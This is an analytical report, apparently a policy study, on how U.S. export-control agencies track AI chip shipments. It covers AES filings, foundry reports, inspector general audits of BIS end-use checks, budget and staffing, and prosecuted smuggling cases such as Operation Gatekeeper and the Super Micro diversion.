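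Smugglers can lie to any customs service. Chinese chip sellers told journalists that they relabeled shipments as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist. A transfer within a country produces no customs declaration because the server crosses no border. If a Malaysian data center sells its servers to another company in Malaysia, the only records may be an invoice and a bank transfer.

A license file shows that BIS approved a shipment, but the shipment may never happen. Only about half of approved licenses are used, former BIS official Matt Borman said in remarks reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. BIS can check AES to see what was shipped under a license to export from the United States, but it has no such check for re-exports. BIS also applies a presumption of denial to re-exports of AI chips to China, so even an honest reseller has little reason to apply for a license.

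Company records contain the most detail, but they become less detailed further along the supply chain. Grunewald and Fist found that American chip firms often do not know where their chips end up, and they attribute this partly to the law. A company faces criminal penalties only for willful violations, and BIS has reportedly been reluctant to impose civil penalties without proof that the company knew. Firms therefore have an incentive to do only minimal checks. Some do more, for example by auditing their distributors' sales data or banning resale by contract, but most smuggling probably starts after the distributor has sold the chips.

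Because foreign companies' files are hard to get, Avellar and Grunewald would use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers. Those checks are worthwhile but would not cover resellers.

Warranty records could fill part of the gap. A repair request links a serial number to a customer and an address months or years after the sale, which few other records do. But the owner of a smuggled server has good reason to avoid the manufacturer and use an independent repair shop.

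### What the foundry reports leave out

Foundry reports are the only U.S. record that starts at the factory in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Special Reporting and Notification* requires a foundry to report each quarter on the 3A090.a chips it has made for "authorized" designers. Each report includes the designer's name and address, the product names, the quantity sold and a completed customer-vetting form. The report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, so BIS may learn of a sale four months after it happens.

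Foundries don't have to report sales to chip designers that the Bureau of Industry and Security has already approved. The bureau's *Approved Integrated Circuit Designers* includes Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, so most of the chips that smugglers want need not appear in foundries' filings.

The remaining designers are smaller, and each may appear in the quarterly reports only briefly. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a designer that applies for approval after April 13, 2026, keeps its authorized status for 180 days, so it should appear in two or three reports before it wins approval or loses that status.

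The reports could help BIS notice another front company like the one Huawei used to order what may have been millions of chips from TSMC. But they don't track chips beyond the designer, and they don't include serial numbers. BIS requires serial numbers in separate reports on some high-performance computers and thermal cameras, but only for exports from the United States.

In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the foundry rule had lost much of its effect. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she pointed out that the rule makes a foundry presume that a chip is controlled but does not itself require a license. For that, it relied on the worldwide license requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing. The November 2026 rule should restore some of the foundry rule's effect, because a chip presumed to be 3A090.a now generally needs a license for Malaysia or Singapore.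 A front company in Japan would still be outside that requirement unless it had a Chinese parent, and front companies are set up to hide such ownership.

Warren also asked for every foundry report and vetting form submitted since May 13, 2025. She is the committee's senior Democrat. A 2018 law entitles her and the chair to information that BIS has collected under the EAR, but outside researchers have no similar right.

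### Who may see AES data?

AES records could help a foreign customs service check whether servers arriving from Texas are the ones the seller declared, but U.S. law makes the records difficult to share. The federal regulation *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* (eCFR) limits the filings to official use by authorized federal agencies, and an exporter may see only the information it supplied itself.

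Even federal agencies can lose access to AES data. GAO found that the State Department's agreement with the Census Bureau to receive the data expired in November 2011. The Census Bureau kept sending the data for about three months, then stopped until the two agencies could sign a new agreement.

U.S. officials may not give an export filing to a foreign government without special authorization. Exporters may not share the official filing either, but they may share their own invoices. A Malaysian investigator can therefore ask the Texan seller for the invoice, but not for the AES record that would help verify it. The Secretary of Commerce can release data in the national interest and could use that power to set up a standing arrangement with an ally, which would need the Secretary's prior approval.

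The same restriction complicates proposals for private auditors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors accredited by BIS could compare AES filings with invoices, licenses and shipping documents. But the regulation bars exporters from giving the official filing to nongovernmental bodies "for any purpose", so an exporter could not simply pass it to its auditor. Avellar and Grunewald propose sharing the data through a secure BIS platform, but that would probably need the Secretary's authorization too.

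Researchers have only published statistics and ocean manifests, the cargo lists that ships carry. Manifests can be public, although shippers may ask Customs to hide their names and addresses. Ocean manifests are of little use for tracking chips, which usually travel by air.

Keeping the filings secret prevents a company's rivals from learning who its customers are and what they pay. This is a strong reason not to publish the filings, but a weaker reason not to share individual records with an allied customs service that is already investigating the shipment.

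### Permits in Malaysia, Taiwan and Singapore

Some transit countries have begun to create their own records. Malaysia went furthest in 2025, when its trade ministry announced on July 14 that companies needed a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of U.S. origin. The ministry invoked a section of the country's Strategic Trade Act that covers goods not on the national control list. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving such goods if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse them.

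Malaysia's permit requirement gives its officials a declaration before the chips leave the country, which BIS cannot get from AES. The requirement is most useful against careless resellers, because a smuggler can describe the servers as ordinary computers or claim to have suspected nothing. It also does not apply when servers change hands inside Malaysia.

Taiwan's measure depends on the buyer. In June 2025, its trade authorities added Huawei, the Chinese chip maker SMIC and hundreds of other organizations to a list of parties to which Taiwanese companies may not ship strategic high-tech goods without a permit. Many of the servers first ship from Taiwan, so refusing a permit there can stop a shipment before it reaches a reseller. But the list will not include a shell company that smugglers registered recently.

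In 2025, Singapore used its existing fraud law to charge three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the goods would go. Its government said it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take account of them. The fraud law can punish a false statement after the event, but it does not produce a regular record of AI chips leaving the port.

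All these files belong to the governments that collect them. BIS benefits only if those governments share them, and the confidentiality rules limit what BIS can offer in return.

### Data from third countries

Borman, who left BIS in early 2025 after more than two decades, recalled that the agency gained real expertise on what exporters shipped under their licenses only in George W. Bush's second term. Before then, it knew much more about what it had approved than about what had left the country. He called the change a "huge inflection point" and said the next would be "to know what's leaving third countries and where is it going," which he regards as the agency's next big problem.

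His comparison is persuasive because BIS is in roughly the same position now as it was then. It can read a license for a re-export but has no regular way to learn whether the goods moved. Borman did not estimate how many violations the extra data would expose, and he warned that the agency also needs enough people to analyze it. Dozens of career officials had left U.S. enforcement agencies in the first months of 2025. Grunewald and Fist have proposed that companies notify BIS of large re-exports and transfers of AI chips, so that the agency would get such data without having to wait for foreign governments.

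Even if every exporter entered the correct ECCN in every AES filing, those filings would not cover a server built in Taiwan and sold through Singapore to Malaysia, because the seller would have no AES filing to complete.

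## How does the enforcement agency turn shipment records into inspections?

Officials can compare filings at a desk, but they usually have to send someone to find out where the goods went. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks, in which officials assess a buyer before the goods ship. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, which can reveal a diversion but usually come too late to prevent it.

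### From a filing to a visit

The Commerce Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, has audited these checks twice since 2020. The table follows the five steps in the Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026).

| Step | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Export compliance specialist | Searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports, and proposes checks |
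| Scheduling | Specialist and inspector | Notify the foreign government, the company or both, and arrange the visit |
| Inspection | Export control officer or special agents | Visit the buyer, look for the goods and collect evidence |
| Documentation | Specialist, then supervisor | Specialist records the results and proposes a rating within five days; supervisor makes it final |
| Reporting | Specialist | Opens a lead or puts the company on a list, depending on the rating |

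The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020) describes how specialists look for shipments to inspect. They view AES filings through the Automated Targeting System, a Customs and Border Protection tool that compares cargo data with law-enforcement records. They can filter the filings by ECCN or by whether the export had a license. Filtering by ECCN misses any H100 filed as EAR99. When a shipment looks doubtful, the specialist asks the exporter or freight forwarder for the paperwork and generally proposes a visit only if the doubt remains.

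Export control officers, whom BIS posts at U.S. embassies and consulates, made about 88 percent of the visits in 2025. Pairs of special agents travel from the United States to some of the countries the officers do not cover. Because the foreign government or the company hears about the visit in advance, a dishonest buyer has time to stage what the inspectors will see.

A "favorable" rating means the buyer is using the goods as the rules allow, and no further action is needed. "Unfavorable" means the inspector found signs of a violation, such as missing goods. The specialist must then open an investigative lead and add the company to an internal watch list. "Unverified" means the inspector could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it. That company also goes on the watch list, and the specialist may nominate it for the public Unverified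 List.

### What the auditors found in 2026

The May 2026 audit concerned goods that might reach Russia or Belarus and did not examine AI-chip checks separately. The auditors began with 2,988 end-use checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, of which BIS had marked 676 as mainly about those two countries. They reviewed 157: all 38 unfavorable checks, all 94 unverified ones and 25 favorable ones picked by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks, and their supervisors. They had planned to examine penalties too, but BIS had closed only 7 of the 290 cases it had opened, because a case generally takes four to five years.

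Each specialist chose shipments in their own way. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years. None had done a risk assessment for their region or recorded how they chose shipments, so a supervisor could not find out which ones a specialist had considered and passed over. The auditors concluded that most specialists did not know about or did not use the yearly list of targeting priorities that BIS issues. The interviews they cite support this only weakly, because most specialists did not say whether they used the list and one was unfamiliar with it.

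The specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and kept track of them in spreadsheets. A senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack." BIS had built its case system to track investigations. It could not merge data from several sources or import a filing, so specialists retyped the details. Their search tools also did not alert them when a shipment showed a known warning sign. Suppose a new filing lists a reseller that an inspector failed to find a year earlier. Software that linked the two records could flag the shipment at once, but a specialist working from two spreadsheets would have to think to compare them.

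The case system lacked shipping documents or other supporting evidence for 111 of the 157 checks, or 71 percent. When the auditors asked, specialists supplied additional documents for 79 of these. They could find nothing for seven checks, not even the inspector's trip report. BIS's guidance explicitly required only the trip report, so many of the gaps may not have broken any written rule.

The auditors deliberately focused on checks that had gone badly, so the 71 percent figure does not describe all 676 checks. But even if all 25 favorable checks in the sample lacked records, at least 86 of the other 132 did too. BIS is most likely to need evidence for a penalty in those 132 cases.

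BIS often followed up on bad results late or not at all. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks produced no investigative lead. After the 94 unverified checks, specialists put the company on the watch list promptly in 26 cases, late in 53 and never in 15. The longest delay was 706 days, and specialists added 19 companies only after the auditors asked about them. BIS blamed the workload at the height of the Russia sanctions.

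The watch list flags companies in license applications, so it has little effect on a buyer whose purchases need no license. The Unverified List can also affect those purchases because exporters can see it, but only 8 of the 94 unverified checks led to a listing. For 19 others, specialists acknowledged that they should have nominated the company. One buyer had ignored BIS's request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The inspector recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

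### Do the results show that the checks work?

In its reply, BIS defended the checks by citing their results. The table shows the ratings for Russia and Belarus and each rating's share of that year's checks.

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 (1.1%) | 29 (16.7%) | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 (7.2%) | 65 (12.9%) | 502 |
| Both | 544 | 38 (5.6%) | 94 (13.9%) | 676 |

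BIS wrote that almost 20 percent of the checks were "non-favorable", which it defined as unfavorable or unverified. This is correct, since the two categories together make up 19.5 percent. But the auditors wrote in their summary of the letter that nearly 20 percent had "unfavorable outcomes", which is more than three times the true share. Their summary therefore greatly overstates how often inspectors found signs of a violation.

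BIS also said that the figure "demonstrates the effectiveness" of the checks, which is harder to accept. An unverified rating can be valuable, since a buyer that does not exist at its stated address may well be a front, but it can also mean only that an inspector could not get into a building. The rise in unfavorable results from 1.1 to 7.2 percent is more encouraging, but better targeting is only one possible reason. Evasion may also have increased, because the Russia controls did not exist for the first months of fiscal 2022 and smugglers needed time to find ways around them.

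The auditors also wrote that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported each year, too few to give assurance that the checks reduce the threat. BIS objected that most exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm goods, do not need a national-security inspection.

BIS is right about the farm goods but understates its jurisdiction, which covers even soybeans as EAR99 items. It would be fairer to measure coverage against only goods on the control list, which made up about 11 percent of exports subject to the EAR by value in 2005, according to GAO. Coverage would probably still be low. If specialists had only one million filings to search, and a tenth were for listed goods, 1,840 checks would reach less than 2 percent of the filings for listed goods.

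Neither percentage shows whether BIS is visiting the right buyers. BIS could find out by inspecting a small random sample of controlled shipments and comparing the results with those from shipments the specialists chose. If inspectors found no more problems with the chosen shipments than with the random ones, the targeting would be adding nothing. Neither side offered such a comparison.

BIS accepted four of the audit's six recommendations, including written procedures, training and closer supervision of follow-up. It refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would push inspectors to rush. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets a yearly target. BIS also rejected a study of what automated tools would cost, because work on them was already under way "pending available funding." The auditors then counted that recommendation as implemented,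 which seems too lenient because BIS had neither done the study nor secured the money.

### What had changed since 2020?

The way specialists chose shipments had changed very little since the earlier audit, which covered fiscal years 2015 to 2017. The auditors interviewed six of the seven specialists then doing the job and found that they, too, used different methods, with searches going back anywhere from one month to three years. That audit was not confined to Russia, so the rush of sanctions work cannot explain its findings.

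The case data were also unreliable. The opening and closing dates were the same in 1,440 of 3,106 checks, so managers could not tell from the system how long a check had taken. The auditors tested five of BIS's targeting criteria and found that the reason a specialist entered for a check matched the criterion at most 66 percent of the time.

BIS agreed in 2019 to write standard procedures. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General reviewed the resulting guides and found that they explained how to enter data in the case system but gave too little detail to help anyone choose shipments to inspect.

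The 2020 audit also shows how much work a crude search can create. BIS did not routinely screen unlicensed exports against its lists of restricted companies, so the auditors did, comparing names and countries. They found more than 1,300 possible matches. BIS examined 40 of these and found that 39 had a different address from the listed company and the other was a violation it already knew about. This result partly supports BIS's claim that it lacked the resources for complete screening. But software that also compared addresses could have removed many of the false matches before anyone reviewed them.

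Automatic checks also need monitoring. In September 2017, a fault in AES began letting exporters use a license exception for countries where it did not apply. A BIS analyst reported two such shipments that November, but the fault lasted until late February 2018. The auditors found nine such shipments, three of which gave BIS new leads.

### How far does this apply to AI chips?

BIS records checks on all goods in the same case system, and two audits of different periods found similar weaknesses in how specialists chose which shipments to check. Checks on AI chips therefore probably had the same problems, at least until 2023. In the 2026 audit's one direct link to AI chips, specialists told the auditors that they learned of rule changes, including the October 2022 controls on those chips, by email.

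The percentages for goods Russia wants do not apply to AI servers. Many of those goods are electronic parts that are hard to identify among millions of ordinary shipments. AI servers are fewer, and their high unit values make them easier to spot, but only in filings for servers that leave the United States.

During a visit, an inspector can count the servers in a data center and read their serial numbers, which is impossible with components that a factory has already built into its products. But even an accurate count does not show who is using the servers remotely, and since November 2026 the legality of the arrangement can depend on who those users are.

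The failure to follow up may matter more for chips than for most goods. Smugglers who buy through shell companies can abandon each one after a few purchases, so adding a company to the watch list 706 days later is probably useless.

### Officers, analysts and money

BIS has since grown, and it has asked to grow much faster. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the enforcement staff have "more cases and leads than they can handle" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He was asking for money, but the audit's findings on follow-up are consistent with his claim.

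| | Before | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency's budget | $191 million (2025) | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Officials posted abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

The 2026 budget figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee majority's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*, and most of the other recent figures come from Kessler. The 12 officials reported in Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) are export control officers. Kessler counts 25 "enforcement officials", which may be a wider group, so the number of inspectors may not have doubled in a year. During the period of the 2026 audit, BIS had 11 officers and one analyst abroad.

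GAO found that 52 of BIS's 585 positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024 and that the agency had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs. Some staff have since left. In a July 29 letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Senator Warren cited GAO in writing that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, and she asked how many of the departures were from BIS. The agency's annual report, however, describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026.

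Most of the proposed increase would pay for people. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, BIS wants 290 more enforcement agents, 40 more officers abroad, 57 staff to generate leads and help prosecute cases, and 38 engineers. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued the new agents would pay for themselves in fines. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a few big cases can make up most of such totals. Cadence Design Systems, an American software company, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. A small reseller in Malaysia could not pay fines that large, so fines are a poor guide to what more agents would achieve against chip smuggling.

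Congress has not yet enacted either of two proposals for BIS's funding. The House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 on May 13 for a bill that would give BIS the full $450 million, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). A Senate draft of November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), would provide $414.2 million.

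A stopgap measure funds the government until December 11, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes another as the most likely next step. Such measures generally hold agencies at existing funding levels, so BIS would have to wait for most of the new posts. BIS sought a 59 percent budget increase for 2026 (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025) but received about 23 percent.

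There is less evidence of progress on the data systems. GAO reported that BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget request to begin modernizing them. The same request also lists a reduction in IT contract support (BIS, 2024). GAO also found that information about the parties to a license application was scattered across several systems, some of them classified, so officials at other departments could miss a report on a buyer because they did not know it existed. Representative Crow's 2026 *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* proposes that BIS replace its main systems with a single environment, if Congress provides the money. As of March 2026, BIS still described its new analytical tools as work in progress.

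### Does BIS need more data or more people?

The answer depends on where an investigation fails.

| Problem | What would help |
|---|---|
| A reseller ships servers from Singapore to Malaysia and files nothing in the United States | New records |
| An exporter files H100s as EAR99 | Software or analysts to test the other fields |
| A specialist retypes filings and compares them by eye | Software |
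| No officer is free to visit a data center | More officers abroad |
| A buyer cannot be found, and nobody nominates it for the Unverified List | Supervision and staff time |

Only the first problem is strictly a shortage of data. The audits mostly describe trouble with records that BIS already had. If foreign customs services began sending BIS their declarations, specialists using the tools described in the audit would have more rows to search by hand and might find fewer of the shipments that matter.

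Hiring more inspectors would add to the work of choosing which shipments to check. If 12 officers made 88 percent of the visits in 2025, each averaged about 135, or between two and three a week. Forty more officers working at that rate would add about 5,400 checks a year, so specialists would have to select almost four times as many shipments as they do now. The 57 extra staff for leads and prosecutions would help, but without better software, many of the additional visits could go to buyers of little interest.

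Some results of a check also depend on decisions by BIS's leaders. An unfavorable check can be grounds for putting a company on the Entity List. Warren wrote in July 2026 that BIS had added no one to that list since October 9, 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. She cited a Reuters report that the agency had held back from listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. If that is right, officials had already identified those companies, and more records or inspectors alone would not have been enough to restrict them.

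## What part did shipment records play in known smuggling cases?

In the best-documented AI-chip smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026, the alleged lie was usually about who would receive the chips. Only one case, the investigation the Justice Department calls Operation Gatekeeper, centers on a false description of the goods. Even a correct ECCN only identifies the goods, so officials cannot use it to determine who will end up with them.

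At least three men and one company have pleaded guilty. The claims against the other defendants are allegations, and the law presumes them innocent.

### Operation Gatekeeper: "computer parts"

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to misstate the goods and the recipients. The chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other places, and wire transfers of more than $50 million from China funded the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026.

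One of the charges was probably about the export filing itself. The Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025) described it as "unlawful export of information", which makes little sense for a shipment of chips. KEDT seems to have misworded "unlawful export information activities", the heading of the Census law against false or missing AES filings. If so, Hsu admitted in his plea to breaking the filing rules as well as the export controls.

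Prosecutors have also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who heads the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Both were in custody when the department announced the case in December 2025. The complaint against Gong alleges that intermediaries bought Nvidia chips by claiming the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license. It also alleges that Gong's workers relabeled the chips in American warehouses and that the export papers described them as generic computer parts.

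Some GPU boards belong under tariff code 8473.30, which covers computer parts and accessories, so an official who compared that description with the tariff code might have found that they matched. The correct ECCN would have contradicted the description, but AES would have stopped the shipment only if the filing also gave the true destination.

The value of the goods is harder to disguise. The news outlet The Wire China reports that Hsu ordered 300 Nvidia baseboards, circuit boards that each carry eight GPUs, from Lenovo for $55.6 million, or about $185,000 a board. These may not be the goods that Gong allegedly relabeled, but any "computer part" honestly declared at that price would stand out in a search by unit value.

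The payments also left records. A company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on January 15, 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. One of Fortune Global's suppliers had stated in regulatory filings that Fortune Global was a subsidiary of another company, Shengda. An investigator with the bank record and those filings could have asked who was really paying for the chips. But an export filing does not show who paid the exporter, so officials would have needed another reason to look at Hao Global's bank account.

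The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what started the investigation. Prosecutors accuse Yuan of discussing a false story to get some of the goods released after federal authorities detained them. An official may have found the chips during a routine inspection, or agents already watching the group may have known which shipment to stop.

### Super Micro: a false end user

The largest case involves Supermicro, a California server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

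According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department alleges that at least $510 million worth of American-built servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but it gives no overall total for servers that reached China.

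Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, and allegedly from there to China. Only the first leg required an AES filing, and that filing may have described the hardware correctly, since the department's announcement does not mention a false ECCN. The department alleges that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents to make Company-1 look like the end user.

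An export clerk who believed those papers would have entered 4A090 and named Company-1 as the ultimate consignee. If Company-1 was in Malaysia, for example, and had no Chinese parent, the sale generally needed no license at the time. Nothing in the filing would have caused AES to reject it.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's purchases grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

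The leases could have been checked with the local power company, which would have known whether Company-1 had a connection anywhere near large enough to run its servers. If each server cost $300,000, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought about 8,300 of them. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so running them all would take up to roughly 83 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

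The auditors instead inspected the servers in person. In August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed them non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department end-use check in December. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas, which might have passed a check of box counts and serial-number stickers.

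That inspection probably did not start the case. When the Justice Department announced new charges on December 8, 2026, the attorney general said the investigation had lasted more than a year, so it was probably already under way when the inspection took place. The department has not explained what prompted the investigation. Super Micro's compliance staff had reasons for concern before then, but Nonpro Archive's account does not mention that they reported anything to the government.

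Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and is awaiting trial. Chang is a fugitive.

The December charges are in a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen and fugitive, as a defendant. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that one of Shao's companies develops parts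 for Chinese missile and radar systems. A seller who knew that Shao was behind an order and looked up his other companies would have had a strong reason to refuse it.

*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from the "customer's customer's customer." His explanation fits much of the resale trade, but it fits Company-1 poorly, because Company-1 bought directly from the server builder and two of the defendants held senior jobs there.

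### Singapore: an anonymous tip

Of the three cases, only the Singapore case has a publicly known starting point. Singapore Law Watch reports that the authorities received an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips and were going to Malaysia, and possibly on to an unknown destination. Police and customs officers carried out an operation on February 26, 2025, and prosecutors charged three men the next day. In total, 22 people and companies were under investigation, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025).

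Prosecutors told the court that the case involved $390 million in transactions, according to The Star's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). They linked about $250 million to Alan Wei and Aaron Woon and $140 million to Li Ming, a Chinese national. In April 2026 they charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) alleges that Lim conspired with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell's Singapore branch between November 2023 and February 2025.

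According to the charge sheets quoted in techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, the three men falsely told Dell and Super Micro that the servers would go only to the authorized recipients. In Lim's case, the charge is that the conspirators named Aperia as the end user. Sellers rely on such statements when they fill in the "ultimate consignee" on an AES filing. But Dell's Singapore branch may have supplied servers that had never been in the United States, and those would have had no AES filing.

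Comparing two records could have exposed the alleged fraud. Dell had a statement that the servers would stay with Aperia, and Singapore's customs service would normally have had a declaration when the servers left for Malaysia. But Dell could not see the declaration, and customs officers had no routine access to Dell's sales files.

Ownership records would have been less useful. Investigators told the court that Li and his spouse were closely associated with a nominee shareholder in one of the companies. A nominee holds shares on someone else's behalf, so a search of the company register would have turned up the nominee's name but not necessarily Li's.

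The Singapore case is not yet evidence that chips reached China. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Malaysia was the final destination. The case has moved slowly, partly because the records are in several countries. The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned* reports that prosecutors asked for more time at a 2025 hearing because the police needed answers from parties overseas.

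### Smaller and newer cases

In a much smaller Florida case, federal prosecutors charged four U.S. residents in November 2025 with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The chips allegedly traveled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand (Fortune, 2025). A Tampa man who used a fake real estate office has since pleaded guilty in what appears to be the same case. *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) puts the scheme at $4 million. A real estate firm has little use for AI chips, so a quick look at the buyer's business should have prompted questions.

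In another case, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that they sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and planned to send them to China through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the evidence includes a purchase order from December 2023 and that the seller was probably Super Micro. The seller is not charged. An order that never ships produces no AES filing, so the seller's files may be the only trade record of the attempt.

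Two later cases may prove more important. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports. One is a senior manager at Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which relays an Ars Technica report.

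### Which record would have helped?

The table considers four possible additions to what officials had. The answers are inferences from the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

| Case | Complete and true ECCN | Record of re-export | Link to ownership data | Check of the chips themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Yes, if the destination was also true | Only for chips sent through a third country | Perhaps, by identifying who was behind the payments | Yes, before they left the United States |
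| Super Micro | Probably not, since the code may have been right | Yes, for the leg to China | Perhaps, for orders placed by Shao's companies | Yes, if inspectors switched the servers on |
| Singapore | No, since the alleged lie was about the end user | Yes, for the leg to Malaysia | Perhaps, though a nominee held shares | Yes, at the declared end user |
| Florida | Unclear, since it depends on what the exporters declared | Yes, for the legs after Malaysia | Yes, by showing what the buyer's business was | Yes, before export or at the declared buyer |
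| Zheng, Kelly and English | Probably not | Only if the chips had shipped | Perhaps, by showing who was behind the order | Only if the chips had shipped |

A check of the chips would have helped most widely, but it is also the most expensive option.

The "yes" answers for re-export records should be read with caution, because a smuggler will not honestly declare a shipment to Shenzhen. A duty to report re-exports would help mainly by taking away an excuse for missing servers. At present, a reseller who no longer has the servers can claim to have sold them lawfully to someone abroad, and BIS has no record to check the claim against. If resellers had to report every onward sale, they should still have any servers they hadn't reported selling.

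The ECCN is useful in a narrower way. Making the field mandatory catches exporters who leave it blank and makes careless ones look up the code. But prosecutors in these cases allege deliberate deception. Someone willing to invent an end user can also falsely enter EAR99, and officials will discover the lie only by comparing the entry with other evidence, such as an invoice, a data sheet or the contents of the crate. The false entry can then support a separate criminal charge, as it probably did against Hsu.

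### The cases nobody detected

Known cases are a poor guide to how most smuggling works, because they include only detected schemes. Suppose smugglers run 100 schemes. Fifty begin with a false U.S. filing, and officials catch one in five of those. The other fifty begin with a true filing, followed by an unlawful re-export, and officials catch one in 25. Ten cases of the first type and two of the second would then reach court. Anyone who counted court cases would conclude that 83 percent of schemes began with a false filing, when the true share was half.

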